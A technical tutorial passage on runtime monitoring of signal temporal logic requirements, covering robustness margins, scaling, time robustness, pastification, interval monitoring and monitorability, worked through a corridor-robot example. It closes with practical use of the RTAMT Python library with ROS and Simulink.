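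The program makes at most two comparisons per sample on average, whatever the window's length. Each sample enters the queue once, and each comparison in step 2 either removes a sample, which can happen only once per sample, or ends the step. Lemire's algorithm finds both the maximum and the minimum with at most three comparisons per sample on average. However, a single sample can trigger many removals after a long steady fall, so a monitor with a strict deadline for each sample needs spare time to handle them. Memory use can also grow with the window, since the queue may have to hold every sample in it.

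Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, extended the method to unevenly spaced samples joined by straight lines. On such a signal, the maximum over a window lies either at a sample or at one end of the window, so the program only has to compare the front of the queue with the two end values. They also rewrote the timed "until" in terms of simpler operators:

φ U[a,b] ψ = F[a,b] ψ ∧ G[0,a](φ U ψ)

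The two sides have the same margin as well as the same truth value. An "until" without a time limit needs only one backward pass through the trace, and the queue computes the rest.

Donzé and colleagues compared their program with an earlier one, DP-TaLiRo, on 100,000 samples. For F[1,2], theirs took 0.019 seconds and DP-TaLiRo took 16.6. When they widened the window to [1,31], the times rose to 0.021 and 27.3 seconds.

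Nested temporal operators can still take a lot of computation on signals of this kind, because each operator can add points where the result changes slope. In the worst case, the number of points grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. Some random formulas with 20 levels of nesting produced over 10,000 times as many points as the input. Donzé and colleagues doubt that people write such formulas, since deeply nested ones are hard to understand. With a fixed sampling step, the number of points doesn't grow.

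Current tools use the same queue. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents a monitor that processed 100,000 samples in 8.1 milliseconds, both for a G with a window of 50 time steps and for a G over 100 steps with an F over 10 steps inside it. RTAMT produced the same margins but took 280 milliseconds on the first formula and 508 on the second. At 100 samples per second, 100,000 samples cover nearly 17 minutes, so either tool is easily fast enough for a robot with a few such formulas.

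### Metres and metres per second

The corridor robot must satisfy both Formula A and Formula B, and the margin of "A and B" is the smaller of their margins, 0.2 metres and 0.05 metres per second. Formula B also mixes units on its own, because its implication takes the larger of a distance and a speed. Chalupa and colleagues point out that a margin that mixes units has no direct physical meaning. The sign guarantee still holds, but the size of the margin depends on the units. If the robot recorded its speed in centimetres per second, the margin of B would be 0.3 and would come from the distance at t = 1.

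Mixed units can also hide a problem. In an example from *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), a robot's position, on a scale from 0 to 10, must be above 5, and its battery level, on a scale from 0 to 100, must be above 30. At position 6, the margin is 1 for every whole-number battery level from 31 to 100, so the margin alone does not distinguish a nearly full battery from one that is almost too low. Dividing each margin by the range of its signal gives 0.1 for the position and, for the battery, 0.5 at level 80 but only 0.01 at level 31. At level 31, the battery therefore determines the overall margin.

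For the corridor robot, one option is to divide distances by 0.5 m and speeds by 0.2 m/s, the limits in the formulas. The margin of A becomes 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the margin of B becomes 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. Formula B still has the smaller margin, so the margin of both together is 0.25.

Scaling also changes what the tolerance guarantee covers, although the verdict's actual robustness stays the same. Without scaling, a margin of 0.05 covers distance errors below 0.05 m together with speed errors below 0.05 m/s. The scaled margin of 0.25 covers distance errors below 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 m together with the same speed errors.

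The choice of scale can also change which formula appears closer to being violated. Suppose an engineer expects errors of about 0.1 m in distance and 0.02 m/s in speed, and divides each margin by the corresponding error. Formula A then has a margin of 2 and Formula B one of 2.5, so A now appears closer to violation. This scale is easy to interpret, since a margin of 2 means that the verdict stays the same as long as errors are less than twice as large as expected. It is better than the sensor's full range when the margin is meant to show tolerance to error.

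*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) shows how using a single scale for the whole formula can fail. In its example, a car must either stay below a speed of 50 for 10 seconds or exceed 2,700 engine revolutions per minute within 30 seconds. The largest possible margin is 50 for speed and 2,100 for revolutions. In one run the margin is 45, which comes from the speed. Dividing it by 2,100 gives about 0.02, which wrongly suggests that the car barely complied. The proposed fix divides by the range of the part that supplied the margin, which gives 45/50 = 0.9. This makes the result easier to read, but the comparison between the parts is still unfair because it uses their unscaled margins.

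Another method uses the function tanh to compress each predicate's margin into the interval from −1 to 1. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) uses it to stop extreme values from dominating a learning algorithm. For signals that stay between −3 and 3, "x ≥ 10" and "x ≥ 10,000,000" are both impossible to satisfy, and compression makes their margins nearly equal. Compression does not solve the problem of units, because tanh preserves order and sign, so compressing every predicate gives the same result as compressing the final margin. For "A and B", the result is tanh(0.05), or about 0.05, which still comes from comparing metres with metres per second.

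### One moment hides the rest

The margin comes from a single moment, so it doesn't show how often or for how long something went wrong. The margin of Formula A is −0.1 whether the robot is 0.4 m from a person for one sample or for the whole run.

F has the opposite problem, because its margin depends only on the best moment, however bad the others are. Under Formula B, the earlier run in which the robot passed a person at full speed has a margin of 0.05, the same as the run in which it slowed down properly. Formula C distinguishes them, with margins of 0.05 for the good run and −0.1 for the bad one. The robot was 0.4 m/s too fast at the moment of the violation, but the margin is −0.1 because the smallest change that would remove the violation is to the distance. If the person had been just over 0.1 m further away at t = 5, the rule would not have applied. RTAMT has a variant of the margin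 that counts only changes to the robot's own behaviour.

Repairing this with a plain average breaks the sign guarantee. Suppose the smallest distance in the example run is 0.4 m instead of 0.7. The seven margins for "d ≥ 0.5" are then 1.1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Their average is 0.51, well above zero, even though the robot came too close. A definition can keep the sign correct by averaging only the negative margins whenever there are any.

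Averaging makes the tolerance guarantee harder to keep. In the original run, the average margin for A is 0.56 m, but an error of 0.25 m at t = 4 would reverse the verdict. An average is therefore better for comparing runs or improving a controller than for showing how much error is possible without changing the verdict. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* and *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) propose averaged margins.

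Other definitions add margins up instead of averaging them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) review the drawbacks in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*. Some of these definitions accept only formulas in which "not" stands directly before a predicate, and others need special monitoring software. A related logic replaces the temporal operators with weighted sums over a window, but it has no "until", and its users must choose the weights.

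Chen and colleagues instead add an operator to STL. The formula C[a,b]^τ φ is true if φ holds for a total of at least τ time units in the window, consecutive or not. Their example is an electrical standard for equipment such as solar inverters. In any one-minute window, the voltage may exceed 1.7 times its normal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total, 1.4 times for 3 milliseconds and 1.3 times for 16 milliseconds. It may never exceed twice the normal peak. Using only G would forbid any short spike above 1.3 times the normal peak, and using F would allow almost continuous overvoltage.

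The new operator keeps the sign guarantee, and formulas that don't use it have their usual margins. The operator's margin is still a single value from the window, so it does not show how much of the permitted time a system has used. The engineer also has to know in advance how much time is acceptable. The electrical standard specifies this, but for the corridor robot someone would have to decide how many seconds of fast driving near a person are too many.

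### Being late

The margin is measured in the units of the signals, so it does not show how close the robot came to missing a deadline. If the robot's speed at t = 3 had been 0.18 m/s instead of 0.3, it would have met the two-second deadline a second early. The margin of F[0,2](v ≤ 0.2) at t = 2 would still be 0.05, because the largest value of 0.2 − v in the window would still be the one at t = 4. Donzé and Maler make the same point with three signals that must be positive at some time in a window. One is positive for much of the window, another has a brief spike, and the third becomes positive just before the end. All three have the same margin because they reach the same peak.

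They propose measuring robustness in time as well. For a predicate p at time t, they define two numbers:

- θ⁻ is the length of time for which p has already had its present truth value.
- θ⁺ is the length of time for which p will keep it.

θ⁻ and θ⁺ are both positive if p is true and negative if p is false. The usual minima and maxima combine the values of each into a result for the whole formula. If the result for θ⁻ is s, the verdict stays the same when predicates change late by less than s. The result for θ⁺ gives the same guarantee for predicates that change early. When time advances in whole steps, the verdict also stays the same for a shift of exactly s steps.

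In the example run, "v ≤ 0.2" becomes true at t = 4, the last moment of the window that opens at t = 2. It has then been true for 0 seconds, so θ⁻ is 0 and the robot had no time to spare. In the run where the robot slows down at t = 3, the predicate has been true for 1 second by t = 4. The time margin is therefore 1 second, so the robot could have slowed down up to 1 second later and still met the requirement.

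Delays that affect only some signals can do more harm than delays that affect all of them equally. In an example from *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022), a requirement on two signals tolerates a shift of 12 steps if both move together, but only 3 steps if they can move separately. The corridor robot's speeds still match its distances if all the data arrive one second late, but if only the speeds are late, the monitor receives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 m/s in the critical window and reports a violation that never happened. θ⁻ and θ⁺ each cover shifts in one direction, and *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) addresses cases where some predicates move earlier and others later.

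A time margin does not measure the size of a violation, since speeds of 0.201 m/s and 0.6 m/s both count as "not slow". It can also jump, as when the speed at t = 3 rises from 0.18 to 0.201 m/s and the time margin drops from 1 second to 0. Donzé and Maler consider such jumps unavoidable. A single bad part still hides the others. In an example from *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022), a signal completes one of two subtasks, but the failed one determines the time margin of the whole task.

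Donzé and Maler also combine the two kinds of margin. They count a predicate as true only if it holds with a margin of at least c, then compute the time margin under that condition. In the run with 0.18 m/s at t = 3, the robot can tolerate a delay of 1 second if a speed margin of 0.02 m/s is enough. If the speed margin must be 0.05 m/s, only the samples from t = 4 onwards qualify, and the robot can tolerate no delay. Varying c gives a curve of trade-offs instead of a single number, so an engineer who wants an alarm threshold has to choose a point on it.

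## Getting a verdict while the system is running

At t = 2 in the example run, someone has just come within 1.0 m of the robot, which is moving at 0.5 m/s. Formula B gives the robot until t = 4 to slow to 0.2 m/s, so it is too early to know whether it will comply. A monitor that treated the trace as complete would find no slow sample in the window and compute a margin of −0.1. It would report a violation at t = 2 and t = 3, then withdraw it at t = 4, when the robot has slowed. The supervisor would get a false alarm nearly every time the robot met someone.

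### The horizon of a formula

The horizon of a formula is the longest time that a monitor may have to wait after a moment t before it can settle the formula's value at t. Yamaguchi and colleagues compute it from the structure of the formula. Writing h(φ) for the horizon of φ, the rules are:

| Formula | Horizon |
|---|---|
| a predicate | 0 |
| ¬φ | h(φ) |
| φ ∨ ψ, φ ∧ ψ, φ → ψ | the larger of h(φ) and h(ψ) |
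| F[a,b] φ, G[a,b] φ | b + h(φ) |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | b + the larger of h(φ) and h(ψ) |

F[0,2](v ≤ 0.2) therefore has a horizon of 2 seconds. The upper bounds of nested windows add up. For example, F[0,2] G[0,3](v ≤ 0.2) requires the robot to become slow within two seconds and then stay slow for three. Its horizon is 2 + 3 = 5 seconds, because the slow period may start at the last permitted moment. Past operators do not extend the horizon, since the monitor already has the data they need.

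Formulas A, B and C all begin with a G that has no time limit, which gives them an infinite horizon, so a monitor can never confirm them while the robot keeps running. In practice, the monitor drops the outer G and evaluates the rest of the formula separately for each moment. A violation at any moment violates the whole formula. Without the G, Formulas A and C have a horizon of 0, and Formula B becomes the response condition d ≤ 1.0 → F[0,2](v ≤ 0.2), with a horizon of 2 seconds.

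### Waiting for the data

One solution is to wait until the horizon has passed. Pastification rewrites a formula about a bounded future as one about the past, which the monitor can evaluate as soon as the data have arrived. Let Π(φ, k) be the rewritten form of φ when the monitor evaluates it k seconds late. For the whole formula, k starts as the horizon, and these rules then apply from the outside in:

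| Part of the formula | Rewritten form |
|---|---|
| Π(f > c, k) | O[k,k](f > c) |
| Π(¬φ, k) | ¬Π(φ, k) |
| Π(φ ∨ ψ, k) | Π(φ, k) ∨ Π(ψ, k) |
| Π(F[a,b] φ, k) | O[0,b−a] Π(φ, k−b) |
| Π(G[a,b] φ, k) | H[0,b−a] Π(φ, k−b) |
| Π(φ U[a,b] ψ, k) | Π(φ, k−b) P[a,b] Π(ψ, k−b) |

G is short for ¬F¬, so its rule follows from the rule for F. The extra operator P, or "precedes", evaluates a timed "until" from the end of its window.

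Yamaguchi and colleagues apply the rules to the request-and-grant condition req → F[0,5] gnt. The horizon is 5, so k starts at 5.

1. The implication passes k = 5 to both sides.
2. On the left, the predicate req becomes O[5,5] req, meaning "there was a request exactly 5 seconds ago".
3. On the right, F[0,5] gnt becomes O[0,5] Π(gnt, 0). With k = 0, gnt stays as it is.

The result is O[5,5] req → O[0,5] gnt, which means that if there was a request 5 seconds ago, there must have been a grant since then.

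The robot's response condition becomes O[2,2](d ≤ 1.0) → O[0,2](v ≤ 0.2) in the same way. Its margins from 2 to 6 seconds are 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, which are the original condition's margins from 0 to 4 seconds, each two seconds late. The outputs at 0 and 1 seconds are meaningless because no sample is two seconds old yet, so O[2,2](d ≤ 1.0) is false and the implication is true by default.

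Past formulas also take little computation to monitor. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) reports that the monitoring library Reelay takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation. Its monitors update a stored state with each new observation instead of reprocessing the history.

### Reporting what is still possible

Before all the samples have arrived, a monitor can report the lowest and highest margins that the formula could still reach, a range that Deshmukh and colleagues call the robust satisfaction interval. For a sample that has arrived, both ends of a predicate's interval equal its margin. For a sample still to come, the ends are the lowest and highest margins that the signal's range allows. The usual rules then combine the lower ends and the upper ends separately, except that negation turns [l, u] into [−u, −l].

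Suppose the robot's speed is always between 0 and 0.8 m/s. The margin of "v ≤ 0.2" for an unseen sample is then between −0.6 and 0.2. The response condition for t = 2 develops as follows:

| Time now (s) | Newest 0.2 − v | F[0,2](v ≤ 0.2) | Response condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.3 | [−0.3, 0.2] | [−0.1, 0.2] |
| 3 | −0.1 | [−0.1, 0.2] | [−0.1, 0.2] |
| 4 | 0.05 | [0.05, 0.05] | [0.05, 0.05] |

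The lower end in the last column starts at −0.1 rather than −0.3 because the implication's value is the larger of the speed margin and d − 1.0, and d − 1.0 is −0.1 at t = 2. At 4 seconds the window is complete, and both ends of the interval equal 0.05.

An interval can settle the verdict before the horizon has passed. If the robot had slowed to 0.1 m/s at t = 3, the interval would have been [0.1, 0.2]. Both ends are positive, so the monitor could have reported success one second before a pastified monitor would.

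Intervals also give verdicts for the two windows that the recording cuts off. For the window that opens at t = 5, the monitor has already recorded a speed of 0.15 m/s, so the interval is [0.05, 0.2] and the condition holds whatever comes next. At t = 6 the person is 1.2 m away, which gives a margin of 0.2. No speed can give a larger margin, so the interval immediately narrows to the single value 0.2. The margin of Formula B over all seven recorded moments is therefore 0.05.

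The interval covers every outcome that the assumed signal ranges allow, however unlikely. It stays at [−0.1, 0.2] from 2 to 3 seconds, even though the robot brakes from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s. A monitor needs a model of the robot to predict what will probably happen next. The assumed ranges must also be right. If the robot can roll down a ramp at 1.2 m/s, the interval's lower end may be too high if it is based on a maximum of 0.8 m/s.

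The method needs little memory. For a formula such as B, the monitor stores the smallest settled margin and the intervals of the windows that are still open. With 100 samples per second and a horizon of 2 seconds, there are about 200 intervals. Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on industrial car models whose simulations typically ran for several hours. Stopping each run once its verdict was certain saved 10–20% of the simulation time in most experiments, and the monitoring added less than 1%.

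### How long an alarm takes

A monitor can report a breach immediately even when the formula has a long horizon. For example, G[0,3](d ≥ 0.5) has a horizon of 3 seconds and is rewritten as H[0,3](d ≥ 0.5), whose window includes the newest sample. A reading below 0.5 therefore triggers the alarm immediately, and the alarm lasts until the last such reading is more than 3 seconds old. At 10 samples per second, one bad reading produces 31 negative outputs, so counting negative outputs overstates the number of breaches.

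Yamaguchi and colleagues used a rule of this kind to keep a simulated Toyota service robot away from obstacles. For the robot's perception they used G[0,7] F[0,5](error < 0.1), which requires the position error to fall below 0.1 m at least once in every 5 seconds. The horizon is 12 seconds, and the pastified form is H[0,7] O[0,5](error < 0.1). The alarm starts only when the error has been too large for 5 seconds, which makes the O false. When perception recovers, the O becomes true again at once, but the H keeps the alarm on for another 7 seconds.

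These delays matter when engineers use alarms to locate a fault. In one simulation, Yamaguchi and colleagues sabotaged the path planner so that the robot hit a desk. The planner alarm came before the collision alarm, and the perception and controller monitors reported no violation, which correctly pointed to the planner. But the planner and collision rules can raise an alarm immediately, while the perception and controller rules raise one only after 5 seconds of failure. If a perception fault caused a collision within 5 seconds, the collision alarm would come first.

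Pastification can add a delay of its own when a formula combines parts with different horizons. Suppose an engineer joins Formula A and the response condition with "and". The whole formula has a horizon of 2 seconds, so its pastified form is

O[2,2](d ≥ 0.5) ∧ (O[2,2](d ≤ 1.0) → O[0,2](v ≤ 0.2)).

The monitor now takes two seconds to report a person at 0.4 m, and the robot, moving at 0.6 m/s, covers 1.2 m in that time. An interval monitor would report the breach immediately, because the upper bound of a conjunction is negative as soon as the upper bound of any one conjunct is. The simplest fix is to give each formula its own monitor. An engineer can spot the problem by looking for O[k,k] in front of a predicate that should trigger an immediate alarm.

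Some delay comes from the requirement itself. If the robot is allowed two seconds to slow down, a monitor that relies only on observations can't report a failure before those two seconds are up. Stating the rule in terms of the past, as in Formula C, doesn't remove this delay. If the robot never slowed down in the example run, the monitors for Formulas B and C would both raise the alarm at t = 4.

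### True, false and undecided

The verdict is true if the lower end of the interval is positive, false if the upper end is negative, and undecided otherwise. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) defines the same verdicts without margins. A monitor reports "true" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. "True" and "false" are permanent because later data only reduce the set of possible continuations.

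The verdict "?" can mean that a final verdict is still possible or that none will ever come. Researchers call a trace "ugly" if no continuation can lead to a final verdict. Under a definition that goes back to Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, a formula is monitorable if no trace is ugly. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) extends this definition to formulas with time limits and adds a weaker version, which requires only that some trace leads to a verdict. For example, "if the robot starts in patrol mode, it must keep returning to its charger forever" is only weakly monitorable, because the formula is true at once if the robot starts in another mode, but the verdict stays undecided forever if it starts in patrol mode.

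Amara and colleagues use a stricter definition: a monitor must be able to detect every violation or every satisfaction. The following rule for a robot shows the difference, with times in minutes:

G(dock → F[2,5](leave ∧ F dock))

Suppose that whenever a robot docks, it must leave between 2 and 5 minutes later and eventually dock again. This rule is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition, because at any moment the robot could still dock and then fail to leave in time, which would make the verdict "false". The rule fails a stricter definition, which requires that a monitor can detect either every violation or every satisfaction. If the robot leaves on time and never returns, the monitor stays undecided forever and misses the violation. It can't detect every satisfaction either, because a robot that has kept the rule so far may still break it. A formula can meet the stricter definition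 even if a monitor would miss some violations, as long as it can detect every satisfaction. For a safety rule, an engineer should therefore check that a monitor can detect every violation.

Adding a time limit to the second F lets the monitor detect every violation of this rule. If every operator has a time limit, the monitor always reaches a final verdict, however deeply the operators are nested. For example, G[0,60](req → F[0,5] gnt) has a horizon of 65 seconds, so the monitor can confirm it or report a violation by then.

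Even when a formula is monitorable, a monitor may not give the earliest possible verdict. Grosen and colleagues note that software can compute the earliest verdict for formulas without single-point windows such as [5,5]. Amara and colleagues point out that no algorithm can do this for every formula when single-point windows are allowed. Their monitors never give a wrong verdict but may give a correct one later than necessary.

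Interval monitoring can also miss the earliest verdict, because it handles each predicate separately. For example, a robot might be commanded to follow at 0.3 m or less while also being required to stay at least 0.5 m away. For an unseen distance between 0 and 10 m, the interval rules give a highest possible margin of 0.3, so the verdict is undecided. The highest margin any distance can achieve is −0.1, at 0.4 m, so a violation is already certain. Deshmukh and colleagues state that their rules give the exact interval, but the computed interval can be wider when two predicates depend on the same unseen value.

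Anticipatory monitoring tests whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the whole formula. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a number x that must rise at every step and equal 2 at some point. After the readings 0 and 3, x cannot reach 2 without falling, so the monitor reports a permanent violation. A monitor that checked the two requirements separately would not yet report one, because each could still be satisfied on its own.

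The usual way to build such a monitor is to translate the formula into an automaton beforehand, but this can take too long for large formulas. Winkler and colleagues instead rewrite the formula after each observation, keeping only what remains to be checked. On formulas without arithmetic, their method solved 18% more test problems than the automata, though the automata were about twice as fast on problems both could solve. Running both methods in parallel solved about 30% more. When formulas include arithmetic conditions like those on x, no algorithm can decide every case.

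Winkler and colleagues also divide "undecided" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated", depending on the verdict if the run stopped now. "Every request is eventually granted" is currently violated while a request is waiting and currently satisfied otherwise. It never gets a permanent verdict, but the current one still tells an operator whether a request is open. Deshmukh and colleagues compute the corresponding margin with a single stored value T. If p is the newest margin of "no request" and q that of "grant", the update is

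T ← max(q, min(p, T)).

A request without a grant makes T negative, and it stays negative until a grant arrives.

### Breaches between samples

The example run uses discrete time, with samples at a fixed period. In dense time, timestamped messages can arrive at any moment. Yamaguchi and colleagues assume that a signal keeps its last value until the next message.

Suppose that, in the example run, the person steps to 0.4 m from the robot at 3.3 seconds and back to 0.75 m at 3.7 seconds. A monitor that samples once a second reads 0.8 m at t = 3 and 0.7 m at t = 4, so it still computes a margin of 0.2 for Formula A. If the scanner sends a message whenever the distance changes, a dense-time monitor receives these values:

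| t (s) | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (m) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| d − 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The dense-time monitor reports the violation at 3.3 seconds, but it can't recover values that were never measured. If the scanner measures only once a second, the monitor uses the value 0.8 m until t = 4 and also misses the violation.

Sampling also shifts deadlines. If the distance fell steadily from 1.3 m at t = 1 to 0.9 m at t = 2, the person came within 1.0 m at 1.75 seconds, and the robot should have been slow by 3.75 seconds. The discrete monitor first detects that the person is within 1.0 m at t = 2, so it sets the deadline at t = 4. Sampling can delay a deadline by almost one sampling period, which is serious at one sample per second but minor at 100.

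An event-driven monitor also needs a timer, because the verdict can change when no event arrives. In an example from Grosen and colleagues, event a must occur in the first 10 time units, and event b must not occur in the first 20. If a occurs at 3 and an unrelated event at 7, the verdict at 7 is undecided, because b could still occur too early. By 22 the formula is true, although no event has occurred since 7. Similarly, when a grant is missing, no event marks the end of its deadline. For requirements given as deterministic timed automata, Grosen and colleagues show how to compute the minimum time before a final verdict is possible, so there is no point in querying the monitor before then.

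The scanner may also be silent because it has failed. A monitor that keeps using the last distance of 0.8 m would then keep reporting a safe margin. One precaution is to treat the age of the last scan as a signal and add a rule that limits it.

Discrete time makes it easier to plan the monitor's computing needs, because the number of samples in a window is fixed. In dense time, a burst of messages can put any number of values into the same window. The operator ↑ also works only in discrete time, because it compares a sample with the previous one. A dense-time version of the robot's chime rule would need a separate signal to mark each new approach.

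### Choosing a monitor

For a requirement with a deadline, the choice between pastification and intervals depends mainly on what receives the verdict. Pastification gives one number per sample after a fixed delay, which is enough for a log or a simple alarm. Intervals are better when another program can use an early result, for example to end a simulation. Discrete time suits signals that arrive at a steady rate, such as the robot's speed, while dense time suits messages that devices send at irregular times.

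| Requirement | Suitable monitor | When it can report a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance (Formula A) | its own monitor, with fast sampling or a message for every change | at the first bad reading |
| Slowing down near people (Formula B) | pastification, or intervals if early confirmation is useful | two seconds after the person comes close |
| Staying slow near people (Formula C) | direct evaluation, since it already concerns the past | at the first fast sample after the two-second grace period |
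| Grants from another device within 5 seconds | dense time with a timer | when the 5 seconds have passed |
| Reaching the charger eventually | a time limit, or "currently violated" as a status display | at the time limit, or never without one |

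## Setting up and running a monitor in RTAMT

RTAMT (Real-Time Analog Monitoring Tool) is a free Python library that builds a monitor from an STL formula. *STLCG++* (2025), which presents a competing library, says that RTAMT is now more widely used than the alternatives. The user declares the signals, writes the formula as text, parses it and pastifies it. The monitor then takes samples and returns a margin for each one.

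### Formula B in code

This program runs the response condition of Formula B on the seven samples of the example run:

```python
import rtamt

spec = rtamt.StlDiscreteTimeSpecification()
spec.declare_var('d', 'float')
spec.declare_var('v', 'float')
spec.spec = '(d <= 1.0) implies (eventually[0:2](v <= 0.2))'
spec.parse()
spec.pastify()

d = [1.6, 1.3, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2]
v = [0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.15, 0.4]
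for t in range(7):
    print(t, spec.update(t, [('d', d[t]), ('v', v[t])]))
```

The formula text leaves out the outer G because, according to the RTAMT documentation, live monitors don't accept future operators without a time limit. `parse` checks the syntax, and `pastify` rewrites the formula so that it refers only to the past. By the documented definitions, the seven calls to `update` return ∞, ∞, 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The first two values carry no information. A program that logs alarms has to subtract the two-second delay from the time of the call. For a recorded run, the user calls `evaluate` instead of `update` and can keep the G.

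Formulas A and C need no pastification. For A, `d >= 0.5` returns the current margin at every sample, while `historically(d >= 0.5)` returns the smallest margin so far, which is 0.2 at the end of the example run. The second version suits a log better than an alarm, because it stays negative after a single breach. Formula C becomes `(historically[0:2](d <= 1.0)) implies (v <= 0.2)`.

Two of RTAMT's definitions can surprise a new user. The first is the margin of `x == y`, which is −|x − y| and so is never positive. If the signal `chime` is 1 when the robot chimes and 0 otherwise, `chime == 1` has a margin of 0 at best, and a margin of 0 doesn't determine the verdict. Using `chime >= 0.5` avoids this because its margins are 0.5 and −0.5. The second is `rise`, RTAMT's name for ↑, which treats a condition that is already true at the first sample as having just become true. The chime rule therefore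 also works when someone switches the robot on while standing next to it.

RTAMT can parse a formula that doesn't mean what its author intended. In the first paper on the tool, *RTAMT: Online Robustness Monitors from STL*, Ničković and Yamaguchi (2020) describe a rule that two robots must never come closer than a minimum distance d, but the formula printed below it requires the distance always to be *less* than d. This is presumably a misprint, but RTAMT would still parse the formula.

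### Units and missing samples

RTAMT assumes one sample per second unless the user sets another period. For a scanner that reports 20 times a second, the call is `spec.set_sampling_period(50, 'ms', 0.1)`, where 0.1 allows each interval to be 10% too long or too short. Both bounds of a time window must be whole multiples of the period. For example, a window from 500 to 1,500 ms causes an error if the period is one second.

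The default unit for windows is also the second. If the user changes it to milliseconds without updating the formula, `[0:2]` gives the robot two milliseconds to slow down. This causes an error when the sampling period is 50 ms, but not when it is 1 ms. Writing the unit inside the window, as in `[0s:2s]`, removes the risk.

A discrete-time monitor treats samples as evenly spaced even if their timestamps are not. When the interval between two samples falls outside the tolerance, RTAMT increases `sampling_violation_counter` and continues monitoring. If every other scan went missing, a window meant to cover two seconds would cover four, and a robot that slowed down too late could still get a positive margin. The program that calls the monitor therefore has to check the counter and treat an increase as a fault.

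### The parser and the evaluator

RTAMT has two layers. The syntax layer uses the parser generator ANTLR4 to turn the formula's text into a tree with an operator at each branching point. Pastification then converts this tree into one with only past operators. Both steps happen once, before the first sample, so Yamaguchi and colleagues wrote the layer in Python, favouring flexibility over speed.

The semantics layer computes the margins by walking through the tree, and a live monitor does this at every update. The layer has separate programs for discrete and dense time, and for live and recorded data. The program for live monitoring in discrete time also has a C++ version, called the C++ back end.

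Separating syntax from semantics makes the language easier to extend. A developer adds a new operator by putting its name and grammar in the syntax layer and its evaluation rule in the semantics layer. The rest of the library stays the same.

The current release, 0.4.10, dates from September 2026. It runs on Python 3.8 to 3.12 but not on 3.13 or later, because the version of ANTLR it depends on doesn't support them. The usual command, `pip install rtamt`, installs only the Python monitors. A user who wants the C++ back end has to download the source code and compile it. The documentation gives instructions for Ubuntu 22.04.

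### Connecting the monitor to a robot or a simulation

Many robots run on ROS, the Robot Operating System, in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages on named channels called topics. For example, a laser scanner's node publishes distances on one topic, and any other node can subscribe to it. An add-on called RTAMT4ROS runs the monitor as another node, so the robot's existing software doesn't have to change. The user writes a short text file with the formula, the type of each variable and the topic that carries it. The node subscribes to those topics, updates the monitor at a fixed rate and publishes the margin on its own topic.

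In the code that Yamaguchi and colleagues publish for this node, each incoming message overwrites the previous one, and the monitor reads only the latest one at each update. If the scanner publishes 40 times a second and the monitor updates 10 times a second, the monitor skips three quarters of the scans and can miss a brief breach. If the scanner stops, the sampling counter can't reveal it, because the node supplies its own evenly spaced time steps instead of the message timestamps. The robot therefore needs a separate rule limiting the age of the last scan.

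The published code also relies on rospy, the Python library for ROS 1. A robot running ROS 2 needs different connecting code because ROS 2 uses a different library.

Simulink is a program in which engineers draw a control system as connected blocks and simulate it. RTAMT provides a Simulink block that has the formula as a setting, takes all the monitored signals as one array, and outputs the margin. Engineers can therefore plot the margin next to the signals while designing the controller.

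### Requirements that a run never exercised

A rule can hold only because its condition never came true, as when the corridor robot's scanner reports centimetres instead of metres. The ordinary margin doesn't expose such runs. RTAMT offers an extension called interface-aware STL, in which the user marks each signal as an input, which comes from the surroundings, or an output, which the system produces. It gives two further numbers:

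- **Output robustness** shows how far the outputs are from changing the verdict while the inputs stay as they were. Every predicate that involves only inputs gets the value +∞ if it is true and −∞ if it is false. The other predicates keep their usual margins.
- **Input vacuity** shows how far the inputs are from triggering the rule. Predicates on inputs keep their usual margins, and every predicate that involves an output gets the value 0.

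The usual minima and maxima then combine these values. Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate this with the rule G(req ≥ 3 → F[0,5](gnt ≥ 3)), where the request is an input and the grant is an output:

| What happens | Margin | Output robustness | Input vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request arrives, and the grant signal peaks 3 above its threshold | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| No request arrives; the request signal peaks 1 below its threshold | 1 | ∞ | 1 |
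| A strong request arrives, and the grant signal peaks 2 below its threshold | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| A request arrives that is only 1 above its threshold, and the grant signal peaks 2 below its own | −1 | −2 | 0 |

When no request arrives, the ordinary margin is +1, but the output robustness is infinite because no grant signal could have broken the rule. The run is therefore no evidence that the system answers requests. In the last row, the ordinary margin is −1 because the smallest change that removes the violation is to weaken the request until it no longer counts. This margin doesn't help an engineer who has to repair the grant, which is 2 too low.

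For the corridor robot, the distance d can be the input and the speed v the output. With the scanner that reports centimetres, Formula B has an ordinary margin of 69 on the example run, which looks excellent, while its output robustness is infinite. For the run in which the robot passed a person at full speed, Formula C has an ordinary margin of −0.1 and an output robustness of −0.4, which is the amount by which the robot exceeded the speed limit.

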